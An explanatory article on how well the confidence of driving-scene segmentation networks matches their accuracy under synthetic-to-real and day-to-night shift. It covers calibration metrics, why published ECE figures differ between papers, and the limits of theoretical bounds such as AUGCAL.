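# Calibration of driving-scene segmentation under synthetic-to-real and day-to-night shift

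## Confidence in street-scene segmentation and the two shifts that test it

In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. In driving research, the images come from a camera on a car. The network also gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the labels are correct.

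This agreement is hard to guarantee when the images differ from those in training. Researchers have built standard tests around two such differences, or domain shifts: from computer-game frames to real photographs, and from daytime photographs to nighttime ones. Extensive research on domain adaptation has raised accuracy under both shifts, but researchers have studied confidence much less, and it does not necessarily improve with accuracy.

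### From raw scores to a confidence

For each pixel the network computes one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With z for the raw scores, the probability of class c is

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over all classes. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and that highest probability is the confidence.

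A simplified network with only three classes might give a pixel on a kerb raw scores of 4 for road, 3 for sidewalk and 1 for terrain. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The network labels the pixel road, with a confidence of about 0.71. Doubling all three scores to 8, 6 and 2 raises the confidence to 0.88 but leaves the label, and therefore any accuracy score, unchanged.

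Driving networks usually have 19 classes, so the lowest possible confidence is 1/19, or about 0.05, when all classes are equally probable. An image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has about two million confidence values, one per pixel.

Calibration is a property of many pixels together. *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal as a match between confidence and the observed frequency of correct predictions. In a well-calibrated network, about 70 per cent of the pixels with a confidence near 0.7 have the correct label. If only half do, the network is overconfident at that level. The usual summary score, expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over confidence levels.

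A driving system can use confidence to decide when to withhold a label and ask for a fallback. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, note that if a network misses a pedestrian, a warning that the label is doubtful could help the car avoid a fatal mistake. They also use confidence to weight predictions when merging those for a dark image and a daytime image of the same place, and the same weighting could in principle merge predictions from two sensors. During training, confidence can select which of a network's own predictions to use as labels. All three uses become less reliable when the network is highly confident about pixels it has labelled wrongly.

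### Cheap labels, expensive labels and the dark

People train driving networks on video game images because real images take a long time to label by hand. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard real dataset. Its creators recorded video in 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators then outlined the objects in 5,000 images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image on average, including quality control. These images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The creators keep the test labels private, so adaptation papers commonly report results on the validation images.

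Cordts and colleagues also established the accuracy score that later work uses. For each class, intersection over union (IoU) is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number that belong to the class but were not assigned to it. Papers usually report the mean over classes, mIoU, on a scale from 0 to 100.

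The reference labels are slightly noisy. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96 per cent of pixels, or 98 per cent excluding pixels that either annotator had left as unclear. A few of the "errors" in any calibration measurement are therefore probably disagreements about the reference label.

Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, created the GTA5 dataset by labelling 24,966 frames of the game Grand Theft Auto V at a similar density. This took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds a frame. They had no access to the game's code, so they placed software between the game and the graphics hardware to record which mesh, texture and shader had drawn each patch of the picture. Patches that share all three almost always show the same type of object, so when an annotator labelled one patch, the tool copied the label to every matching patch in every frame. By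 the time annotators reached them, 98.7 per cent of the frames were already more than 90 per cent labelled. Richter and colleagues estimate that outlining the objects manually would have taken at least 12 person-years.

SYNTHIA needs no manual labeling because the game engine that renders its images also supplies the class of every pixel. Ros, Sellart and colleagues (2016), in *The SYNTHIA Dataset*, built a virtual city in Unity with four seasons and adjustable light. Their paper describes 13,400 frames from randomly placed cameras. Adaptation experiments use a version with 9,400 images that shares 16 classes with Cityscapes, according to Prabhu Teja S and Fleuret in *Uncertainty Reduction for Model Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation*.

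Rendered streets look different from photographed ones. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) treats going from computer-generated to real images as an extreme case of domain shift.

Night poses a different problem because the images lack some of the information. For Dark Zurich, Sakaridis and colleagues drove the same routes around Zurich several times in a day and matched the images by GPS. The dataset has 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images without labels, plus 201 labelled night images for validation and testing.

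The follow-up dataset, *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), covers more kinds of bad conditions, with 1,000 labelled images in fog, 1,006 at night, 1,000 in rain and 1,000 in snow. Labelling took 3.3 hours an image, roughly twice the Cityscapes figure. Annotators worked in two passes, first from the image alone and then with the surrounding video and a clear-weather picture of the same place. The second pass let them label invalid regions, which are too dark or degraded for a human to label from the image alone.

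Handling the night shift requires changing the network itself, because processing the images to look more like day lowers its accuracy. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a daytime network on Dark Zurich, where it scored 28.5 mIoU on the unprocessed night images. It scored between 17.9 and 23.0 after histogram equalisation or either of two low-light enhancement methods, and 7.2 after an image-translation network had converted the night images to daytime ones. They attribute the drop to the processed images still not looking like the daytime images in the training set.

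### Learning from images without labels

Target images are easy to collect even where target labels are not. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains a network on labelled source images together with unlabelled target images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write the general objective as a sum:

total loss = source loss + λ × adaptation loss

The source loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For the kerb pixel with raw scores 4, 3 and 1, the loss is 0.35 if the correct class is road and 1.35 if it is sidewalk. The adaptation loss, weighted by λ, uses the target images. Methods differ mainly in how they get a training signal from these unlabelled images.

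Feature alignment is the oldest of the main approaches. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict whether the segmentation network's internal features or outputs came from a source image or a target image, while the segmentation network learns to make the two indistinguishable. If it succeeds, a classifier that works on source features should work on target features too. AdaptSegNet, from 2018, is a common reference method of this type. Because the discriminator compares only domains, the alignment can match target sidewalk features to source road features without being penalized.

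Entropy minimisation works on the target probabilities directly, without the comparison. Entropy measures how spread out a pixel's probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For the kerb pixel it is 0.71, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. ADVENT, from 2019, made low entropy on target images a training goal. Prabhu Teja S and Fleuret explain that this might help accuracy because a good boundary between two classes should run through a region with few examples, and moving the boundary out of a crowded region reduces the entropy of the predictions. But they also point out that swapping the two labels everywhere leaves the loss unchanged, because entropy doesn't depend on which class is which. Entropy can also fall without any label changing. Doubling the kerb pixel's raw scores lowers its entropy to 0.38, but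 the pixel is still labelled road, whether or not that is correct.

Self-training uses the network's own predictions on target images as labels, called pseudo-labels. The common "hard" form keeps only the top class, so the kerb pixel is labelled road and the 0.26 for sidewalk is discarded. Since many pseudo-labels are wrong after a domain shift, methods use confidence to filter or weight them. Prabhu Teja S and Fleuret describe the difficulty of choosing a threshold that keeps out wrong labels but still leaves target data to learn from. They use a separate threshold for each class so that a certain share of every class is kept.

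Modern versions of self-training use two copies of the network, a teacher that produces the pseudo-labels and a student that learns from them. The teacher's weights then move a little towards the student's. In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe self-training as the dominant approach and credit this to the robustness of Transformers, a network design that has replaced many older convolutional ones. They also warn of confirmation bias, in which training reinforces the network's own mistakes.

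Most of the named methods in the calibration literature belong to this line of work. DACS (2020) pastes objects cut from source images into target images, mixing true labels with pseudo-labels. DAFormer moved self-training to a Transformer. HRDA combined high-resolution crops for small objects with larger, coarser crops for context. MIC (masked image consistency, 2022) hides patches of a target image from the student, which must use the surroundings to reproduce the teacher's labels there. MIC is added to other methods, as in "HRDA with MIC". HRDA is also the name of the network design, so an "unadapted HRDA network" is that design trained on source data only.

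Sakaridis and colleagues used self-training to adapt a daytime network first to twilight and then to night, on the assumption that objects are easier to recognise in better light. Adapting directly to night raised accuracy on Dark Zurich from 28.5 to 33.6 mIoU, while the two-stage method reached 38.2. Adding the twilight images in mixed order gave only 34.0, so most of the two-stage method's gain over direct adaptation came from the order. Correcting the twilight pseudo-labels with predictions from matching daytime images raised accuracy to 42.5.

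### How much accuracy adaptation buys

The case for UDA is clearest on GTA5 to Cityscapes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 53.0 mIoU for an unadapted HRDA network and 75.6 for HRDA with MIC. An equivalent network trained on real labelled images reaches about 81. Adaptation closes roughly four-fifths of the gap without using Cityscapes labels in training.

Before that, progress was slower and more uneven. The table compares two early methods with the unadapted network on three shifts. The GTA5 figures come from *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026), the Dark Zurich figures from Sakaridis and colleagues in 2020, and the ACDC figures from Sakaridis and colleagues in 2021. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

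| mIoU | GTA5 to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to Dark Zurich | Cityscapes to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 37.1 | 28.8 | 38.0 |
| AdaptSegNet | 42.4 | 30.4 | 33.4 |
| ADVENT | 45.5 | 29.7 | 32.7 |

Methods that helped with game images barely helped at night, and on ACDC they made the network worse, so a good result on GTA5 is weak evidence about night driving. Some contemporary methods did better on ACDC, with FDA reaching 45.7, but Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that even the best adaptation methods recovered only a small portion of the gain from full supervision. They also noted that most UDA work had used only synthetic-to-real shifts for testing, which they considered less relevant to real cars.

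The mean also does not show which classes improved. In the GTA5 comparison, ADVENT raised mIoU by more than eight points, with road rising from 53.8 to 89.4 and car from 44.1 to 84.8. But scores fell for both classes of people, from 59.4 to 58.7 for person and from 35.3 to 30.5 for rider.

These methods, including MIC, are no longer the most accurate. Newer work builds on vision foundation models, which are large image networks pretrained on large collections of images, often without labels. *VFM-UDA++* (2025) reports a gain of 1.4 points on GTA5 to Cityscapes, and a further 2.4 from more training data. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) keeps a standard segmentation network and uses foundation models only to guide its training. It reports gains of 1.3 points from GTA5 and 1.4 from SYNTHIA. These gains are over different baselines, so they can't be added to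 75.6 to get a new record.

The reported gains are larger at night and in bad weather. *Rein++* (2025) freezes a foundation model's weights, trains only a small added module and the segmentation decoder, and beats MIC by 8.0 points on Cityscapes to ACDC and by 11.3 on Cityscapes to Dark Zurich. MIC is still used as a training recipe. *ICM* (2026) combines it with DINOv3, a recent foundation model, to get a stronger baseline, and reports a lead of more than 1.9 points over earlier methods on ACDC.

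Research on confidence has not kept up with these changes in networks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues study entropy minimisation and HRDA with MIC, and Li and colleagues illustrate the calibration problem with DACS and DAFormer. Both groups measured networks at least a generation older than today's most accurate ones, and it is not yet known how far their results apply to foundation models.

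## How calibration is measured on pixels and why published figures differ

Chattopadhyay et al. and Li et al. both measured calibration after MIC adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes. Their networks use the same type of Transformer encoder and have almost the same accuracy, 75.56 and 75.5 mIoU. Yet Chattopadhyay et al. report an expected calibration error of 2.86 per cent, while Li et al. report 10.42 per cent. The figures probably differ mainly because the two papers average over pixels in different ways, although nobody has tested this directly.

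### Computing the expected calibration error

To calculate ECE, researchers sort the pixels into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of pixels in bin m, |B_m| is its size, and N is the total number of pixels. The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented pixels in three bins.

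| Confidence bin | Pixels | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 150 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0400 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065, or 6.5 per cent. The top bin contributes the most, even though its gap is only a third of the middle bin's, because it holds 80 per cent of the pixels.

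A cruder check compares mean confidence with accuracy over all 1,000 pixels. Here they are 0.855 and 0.795, a gap of 0.060. This gap is slightly below the ECE because the lowest bin is underconfident, which offsets part of the overconfidence in other bins. ECE is never smaller than the overall gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction.

ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated network follows the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it. But the usual diagram doesn't show how many pixels each bin holds. In the example, the middle bin would look by far the worst, but it accounts for only about a third of the ECE.

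Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of day and night pixels, all with a confidence of 0.80, and the network's accuracy is 0.90 on the day pixels and 0.70 on the night pixels. Confidence is off by 0.10 for each group, but accuracy over the whole bin is 0.80, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) prove that because of this cancellation, improving calibration in every part of a dataset can worsen it overall. Suppose the day and night pixels are corrected separately and both end up overconfident by 0.05. The error in each half has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, but the combined ECE has risen from zero to 0.05. De Jorge and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why, when they fitted a separate correction to each group of similar images, using more groups did not steadily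 lower ECE, even on the images used for fitting.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence helps find errors. A network that classifies 80 per cent of pixels correctly and gives every pixel a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect pixels.

### Scores that use the whole set of probabilities

ECE uses only the highest probability at each pixel. Li and colleagues also report two scores that need no bins and depend on the probability of the correct class. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss from training, averaged over test pixels. The Brier score adds up squared differences over all classes:

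Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic)²

where p_ic is the probability of class c at pixel i, and y_ic is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

If the earlier kerb pixel, labelled road with a confidence of 0.71, is really sidewalk, its NLL is 1.35 and its Brier score is 1.05. Doubling the raw scores makes the network more confident in the same wrong label, which raises the NLL to 2.13 and the Brier score to 1.55. A pixel's Brier score cannot exceed 2, but its NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate an average NLL.

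Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score both mix calibration with accuracy. For example, a two-class network that is right on 70 per cent of pixels and always has a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, with an NLL of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.42. One that is right on 95 per cent and always has a confidence of 0.95 is also perfectly calibrated, but its NLL is 0.20 and its Brier score is 0.095. A fall in either score after adaptation could therefore come entirely from better accuracy.

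### Confidence on errors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report overconfidence (OC), which they define as the expected confidence on wrong predictions, and IC-ECE, the calibration error on misclassified pixels only.

In principle, IC-ECE and OC are the same number. Accuracy among incorrect pixels is zero in every bin, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is the bin's mean confidence, and the weighted average of the gaps is the mean confidence of all incorrect pixels. But the published columns differ. For entropy minimisation with MIC, IC-ECE is 77.73 per cent and OC is 82.83 per cent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't explain the difference.

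The IC-ECE and OC columns could differ in segmentation if one is averaged per image and the other over all pixels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the columns also differ in the image-classification experiments, where each image has only one prediction. There the difference is reversed, with 91.45 for IC-ECE and 89.13 for OC in one case. Comparing networks within a single column is safest.

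Confidence on errors is also easy to misread, because even a perfectly calibrated network makes some errors with high confidence. Wang, Gong and Wang (2022), in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models*, computed ECE separately on correctly classified and misclassified pixels for two Transformer networks on ADE20K, a general segmentation dataset. ECE was much higher on the misclassified pixels, and they concluded that errors contribute more to miscalibration than correct predictions do.

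But much of the contrast comes from splitting the pixels this way. Accuracy is 1 among right pixels, so their ECE is 1 minus their mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated network that gives every pixel a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80 per cent of the time would score 0.20 on its right pixels and 0.80 on its wrong ones, where accuracy is 0. By Wang and colleagues' own definition of calibration, a fifth of the pixels with a confidence of 0.80 should be wrong, which conflicts with their statement that a perfectly calibrated model would have almost no confidence in its errors.

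Mean confidence on errors should therefore be compared with that of a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences, not with zero. In the three-bin example, errors have a mean confidence of 0.65 if right and wrong pixels in the same bin have the same confidence. The calibrated network would make 145 errors instead of 205, with a mean confidence of 0.58, so only the difference of 0.07 reflects miscalibration. This benchmark varies between networks because it depends on how each network's confidence is distributed.

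### Whether confidence ranks errors first

Someone who wants to catch errors may care less about the exact values than about whether wrong pixels have lower confidence than right ones. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures this. Imagine withholding labels one at a time, starting with the least confident pixel, and plotting accuracy against the share withheld. The ideal order would remove every error before any correct label. PRR compares the area under the network's curve, A, with the areas for random and ideal orders:

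PRR = 100 × (A_network − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

If one of five pixels is wrong and an error counts as resolved once its label is withheld, PRR is 100 when the wrong pixel has the lowest confidence, 50 when it has the second lowest, 0 when it is in the middle and −100 when it has the highest. De Jorge and colleagues explain that the raw curve favours accurate networks because they start from a higher accuracy. Comparing the curve with the random and ideal orders is meant to remove that advantage.

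The formula uses only the order of the pixels, so PRR doesn't measure whether the confidence values are right. A network that gives 0.98 to every wrong pixel and 0.99 to every right one has a PRR of 100, even if half its labels are wrong. The network with a confidence of 0.80 everywhere has a perfect ECE but a PRR of zero. In practice, the first network's confidence would be hard to use in a car without knowing that the cut-off had to lie between 0.98 and 0.99.

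De Jorge and colleagues also ranked pixels by entropy instead of highest probability and found no significant difference. Sakaridis and colleagues designed a separate score, UIoU, for night images with invalid regions.

### Bins and sample size make little difference

The choice of bins is an obvious possible cause of the gap between 2.86 and 10.42 per cent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use 15 bins, while the formula in Li and colleagues does not specify the number. Most pixels in a street scene have a confidence close to 1, so bins of equal width can put nearly all of them in the top bin.

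De Jorge and colleagues checked whether this matters. They measured a range of networks on Cityscapes, on Indian streets and in bad weather, using three methods:

- bins of equal width, as in standard ECE
- bins with equal numbers of pixels
- a Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure, which has no bins and takes the largest gap between running totals of confidence and accuracy

The three gave almost identical results.

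They also varied the number of random pixels sampled from each image. The measures stabilised at about 10,000 pixels, but they used 20,000, about 1 per cent of a Cityscapes image, to be safe. Li and colleagues sample 10,000, which should be enough for an overall ECE.

Sampling 10,000 pixels per image might not be enough for every class. De Jorge and colleagues tested only the overall error, and the sample from one image may include just a few pixels from a bicycle or a traffic sign. Small samples push ECE upwards because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction. How much this matters depends on whether Li and colleagues combined the images before computing the error for each class, which they don't specify.

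The way people run a network also affects ECE, but far too little to explain the 3.6-fold difference between the two MIC figures. Wang and colleagues tried multi-scale testing, which averages predictions over several sizes of the same image, and it lowered one network's ECE by about 9 per cent of its value.

### Pooled, per-image and per-class averages

That leaves the averaging. There are three common ways to get one ECE from a set of images.

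The pooled version computes one ECE over all pixels. The per-image version computes an ECE for each image and averages over images. Wang and colleagues chose this version because per-image scores are more common in segmentation and because ECE can vary a lot between images, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues follow them. The per-class version computes an ECE for each class and averages over classes. Li and colleagues use it to stop large classes from dominating, and average NLL and the Brier score the same way.

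Pooled and per-image figures both give every pixel roughly the same weight, but they can differ because pooling lets an overconfident image cancel an underconfident one. If the images are the same size and share the same bins, the pooled ECE can't be higher than the per-image mean. Pooling the pixels in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment would therefore give 2.86 per cent or less, which could only widen the gap to Li and colleagues' figure.

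Road and sky can fill much of an image and are fairly easy to label, while riders and traffic signs cover few pixels. A per-class average over 19 classes gives each class equal weight regardless of how many pixels it covers, so rider counts as much as road.

A made-up example shows that this could be enough to explain the difference. Suppose six large classes cover 95 per cent of the pixels and are overconfident by 0.02, while the other 13 cover the remaining 5 per cent and are overconfident by 0.143. The pooled ECE is

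0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.143 = 0.026

while the per-class ECE is

(6 × 0.02 + 13 × 0.143) / 19 = 0.104

These values come from a single set of predictions and are close to the two published figures. The example's numbers were chosen to match those figures, but gaps of about 14 points in small classes seem plausible because networks are often inaccurate on them, as ADVENT was on riders.

The same kind of discrepancy appears without adaptation. Li and colleagues report an ECE of about 6 per cent for networks with the MiT-B5 encoder trained on Cityscapes labels. De Jorge and colleagues report 1.07 and 1.93 per cent on Cityscapes for two training lengths of SegFormer-B5, which has the same encoder. The networks differ in other ways, and de Jorge and colleagues test on only part of the validation images. Still, a gap this large between ordinary Cityscapes networks suggests that the cause is the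 measurement rather than something peculiar to one group's adapted network.

The way pixels are grouped may also contribute to the difference. Li and colleagues don't say whether they group pixels by true class or by predicted class, and the choice can change the ECE a great deal. Suppose a network labels 100 pixels as person with a confidence of 0.80, and 80 of them are people and 20 are riders. The network is perfectly calibrated on those pixels, so grouping them by predicted class gives an ECE of 0. If they are grouped by true class, however, the 20 rider pixels have an accuracy of 0 and an ECE of 0.80, while the 80 person pixels have an accuracy of 1 and an ECE of 0.20. The mean over the two classes is 0.50.

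The difference in averaging is therefore probably the main cause of the gap between 2.86 and 10.42 per cent. This is not proven, because the networks also come from separate training runs and neither group reports both averages for the same network. Until someone does, ECE values can be compared within each paper but not between the two.

The better average depends on the purpose. A per-image ECE mostly reflects calibration on road, building and sky, which cover most pixels. A per-class ECE weights classes equally, as mIoU does, so it better reflects calibration on riders and traffic signs. If adaptation made a network's confidence more accurate on road but less accurate on several small classes, its per-image ECE could improve while its per-class ECE got worse.

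### How calibration can improve while errors become more confident

Two measures can move in opposite directions even when the network design and averaging method stay the same. The table shows an invented network before and after adaptation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels wrong | 30% | 12% |
| Mean confidence on wrong pixels | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Mean confidence on right pixels | 0.90 | 0.97 |
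| Mean confidence on all pixels | 0.84 | 0.956 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.14 | 0.076 |

The overall gap has almost halved, while confidence on errors has risen by 0.15. Both follow from the way the gap combines right and wrong pixels. With e for the share of pixels that are wrong,

gap = e × (confidence on errors) − (1 − e) × (1 − confidence on right pixels)

This difference is 0.21 − 0.07 = 0.14 before adaptation and 0.102 − 0.026 = 0.076 afterwards. The remaining errors have higher confidence on average, but there are so many fewer that their total contribution falls by almost half. ECE behaves the same way when the network is overconfident in every bin.

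Adaptation can raise mean confidence on errors without raising confidence on any individual error. Suppose the network originally misclassifies 30 of every 100 pixels, 18 with a confidence of 0.60 and 12 with a confidence of 0.85, for a mean of 0.70. If adaptation corrects the 18 lower-confidence errors and leaves the other 12 unchanged, the mean rises to 0.85.

Adaptation makes only a limited difference for a car that withholds every label with a confidence below 0.80. Before adaptation, the car would have caught the 18 low-confidence errors and missed the other 12. After adaptation, there are fewer errors to catch, but the car still misses the same 12.

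Adaptation could also make the network more confident in its errors, for instance by training it on its own wrong labels. Comparing each network's mean confidence on its errors can't distinguish this effect from the correction of low-confidence errors, because the two means cover different sets of pixels. Comparing confidence only on pixels that both networks mislabel would come closer to separating the two effects.

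## What theory predicts about adaptation and confidence

Theory does not settle whether adaptation improves or worsens calibration. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived an upper bound on target calibration error, but in its final form the bound is far above the errors researchers measure. The training losses also have opposing effects on calibration. Better features raise accuracy, which narrows its gap with confidence, but entropy minimisation and hard pseudo-labels raise confidence whether or not the label is right.

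### Why calibration on source images does not carry over

Calibration depends on the mix of images as well as on the network. Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.80 to both well-lit pixels, which it labels correctly 90 per cent of the time, and shadowed pixels, which it labels correctly half the time. If three-quarters of these pixels are well lit in the source data, accuracy is 0.80 and the calibration is perfect. If only a quarter are well lit in the target data, accuracy falls to 0.60 and the network is overconfident by 0.20, even though its accuracy on each kind of pixel has not changed.

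This example is a covariate shift, where the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label given the image does not. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that a calibrated model stays calibrated under such a shift if and only if, among all inputs that receive a given confidence, the average true probability of the class is the same in source and target. This condition can hold even when the inputs look quite different.

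In their illustration, the input is a single number, centred on −0.5 in the source and on 0.5 in the target. The confidence and the true probability are both symmetric around zero, so the shift does not change the accuracy at each confidence. But the classifier is miscalibrated in both domains, with a true probability of 0.50 where its confidence is 0.75. ECE could still change if more target inputs had confidences at which the classifier was already badly calibrated.

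A covariate shift can also cause underconfidence. If well-lit pixels became more common in the street example, accuracy at a confidence of 0.80 would rise above 0.80. The covariate shift assumption alone therefore doesn't determine even whether a model will become overconfident or underconfident.

Without that assumption, the guarantees are even weaker. Suppose half the pixels in each of two cities have a confidence of 0.25 and half have 0.75. In the first city, accuracy at the two levels is also 0.25 and 0.75. In the second, the accuracies are swapped, so confidence is off by 0.50 at both levels. Mean confidence and overall accuracy are 0.50 in both cities, and detecting the difference requires labels.

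Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that the same drop in accuracy can occur with a calibration error of 0 or 0.50. They also prove that no method using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration on the target. For some pair of targets that look identical without labels, any such method will be off by at least 0.25 on one of them. Their experiments involve language models that grade answers, but the proofs require only a score and a right-or-wrong outcome.

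### The AUGCAL bound, step by step

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume covariate shift and give each source image x an importance weight, the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source:

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

An image with a weight of 9 is nine times as common in the target as in the source. Let L be a calibration loss that is never negative and has a value for every labelled example. Weighting the source examples then gives the exact average loss on the target:

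E_T[L] = E_S[w × L]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates the two factors. The average of a product is never larger than the square root of the product of the average squares:

E_T[L] ≤ √(E_S[w²] × E_S[L²])

The last step uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, to turn the product into a sum:

E_T[L] ≤ ½ E_S[w²] + ½ E_S[L²]

The first term depends only on how far apart the two image distributions are, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure with the exponential of a Rényi divergence. The second term is the calibration loss on source data. They conclude that target calibration should improve if training lowers the source loss and brings the source images closer to the target images, which is the rationale for their training method, AUGCAL.

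But the last step makes the bound too loose to support that conclusion. The weights average 1 over the source, so their mean square is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when there is no shift. The final bound can therefore never fall below 0.50. Reported ECE for MIC from GTA5 to Cityscapes was 0.03 or 0.10, depending on the paper. ECE could double or halve from either value and still be far below the bound.

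The Cauchy-Schwarz form can be more informative. Suppose 90 per cent of the source images show daylight and 10 per cent show dusk, and the target has the reverse. The weights are 0.11 for daylight and 9 for dusk, and their mean square is

0.9 × 0.11² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11

If the root-mean-square source loss is 0.01, the target loss is at most √8.11 × 0.01 = 0.028. The final bound for the same numbers is 4.06, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

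The 0.028 is a worst case that occurs when nearly all the source loss falls on the dusk images. The average loss is then about 0.0035 in the source and eight times that in the target. If the loss is instead 0.01 on every image, the average stays at 0.01 after the shift.

Recent theory suggests that the mean square of the weights matters beyond this proof. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) identifies it as 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The paper is about conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to choose a threshold so that a set of candidate labels contains the right one at a chosen rate.

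*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the error in that rate scales with √(E_S[w²] / m), where m is the number of labelled source examples. It also proves that no threshold rule for a fixed score can do better on every problem. In the daylight and dusk example, 1,000 labelled source images would limit this error about as well as 123 labelled target images.

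Source calibration can carry over to the target domain if it meets a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups as well as overall. For example, a network calibrated separately on daylight and dusk images stays calibrated however the mix of the two changes. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this to new target distributions, provided the functions used to define the groups can approximate the importance weights well. This still requires source examples of every kind of target image.

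### Where game images and darkness break the assumptions

The weights are finite only if every kind of target image also occurs in the source. Game frames and photographs probably don't meet this condition, because a complete photograph of a Cityscapes street has essentially no chance of appearing in Grand Theft Auto V. Where the source probability is zero, the weight is undefined and the bound gives no limit.

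The same problem appears when researchers estimate the weights. They usually train a classifier to distinguish source images from target images. If the training set has equal numbers of both and the classifier assigns an image a probability c of coming from the target, the image's weight is c / (1 − c). A source image with c = 0.999 gets a weight of 999, and one with c = 0.001 gets about 0.001. If the classifier easily separates game frames from photographs, almost all the game frames would get negligible weights, and the few misclassified as photographs would dominate the average.

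Estimated weights have worked poorly even in image classification. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, tested three adaptation methods on nine shifts between image styles, such as clip art and photographs. They corrected confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single fitted number. When they fitted that number on source labels, the average calibration error on the target was 13.7 to 16.7 per cent, compared with 2.4 to 5.2 per cent when they fitted it on target labels. Two methods based on importance weights did worse than the source fit, at 22.1 to 29.6 per cent. They argue that corrections based on source data assume a higher accuracy than the network reaches on the target.

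Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked whether altering the game images brings them closer to Cityscapes. They measured maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between average features in a trained network, which fell from 5.8 to 5.2 on their scale. But this distance is finite even when the two sets of images do not overlap, so the drop doesn't show that the divergence in the bound is finite or has fallen.

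Darkness also makes it less plausible that labels depend on images in the same way by day and by night. A black patch in a daytime photograph may usually be shadowed road, while an identical patch at night could be road, building or a person in dark clothes. The assumption might hold if the input is the whole image, because the rest of the scene shows that it is night, but whole night images hardly overlap with daytime ones, so the importance weights then fail.

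For game images, the assumption also requires both groups of annotators to follow the same rules. If one group called a low barrier a wall and the other called it a fence, identical pictures would get different labels.

The proof also requires a loss for each example, but ECE is defined only over bins of pixels. The earlier network, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.80, has an ECE of zero, but its gap at each pixel is 0.20 or 0.80 because a single label is either right or wrong. The root-mean-square gap is 0.40. With the weights from the daylight and dusk example, even the Cauchy-Schwarz bound would be 1.14, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

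One could instead use the absolute difference between confidence and the true probability of being correct at each pixel. The average of that difference is never smaller than ECE, so an upper bound on it also bounds ECE. But computing it requires the true probabilities, and making it small on source data is a much stronger requirement than ordinary calibration.

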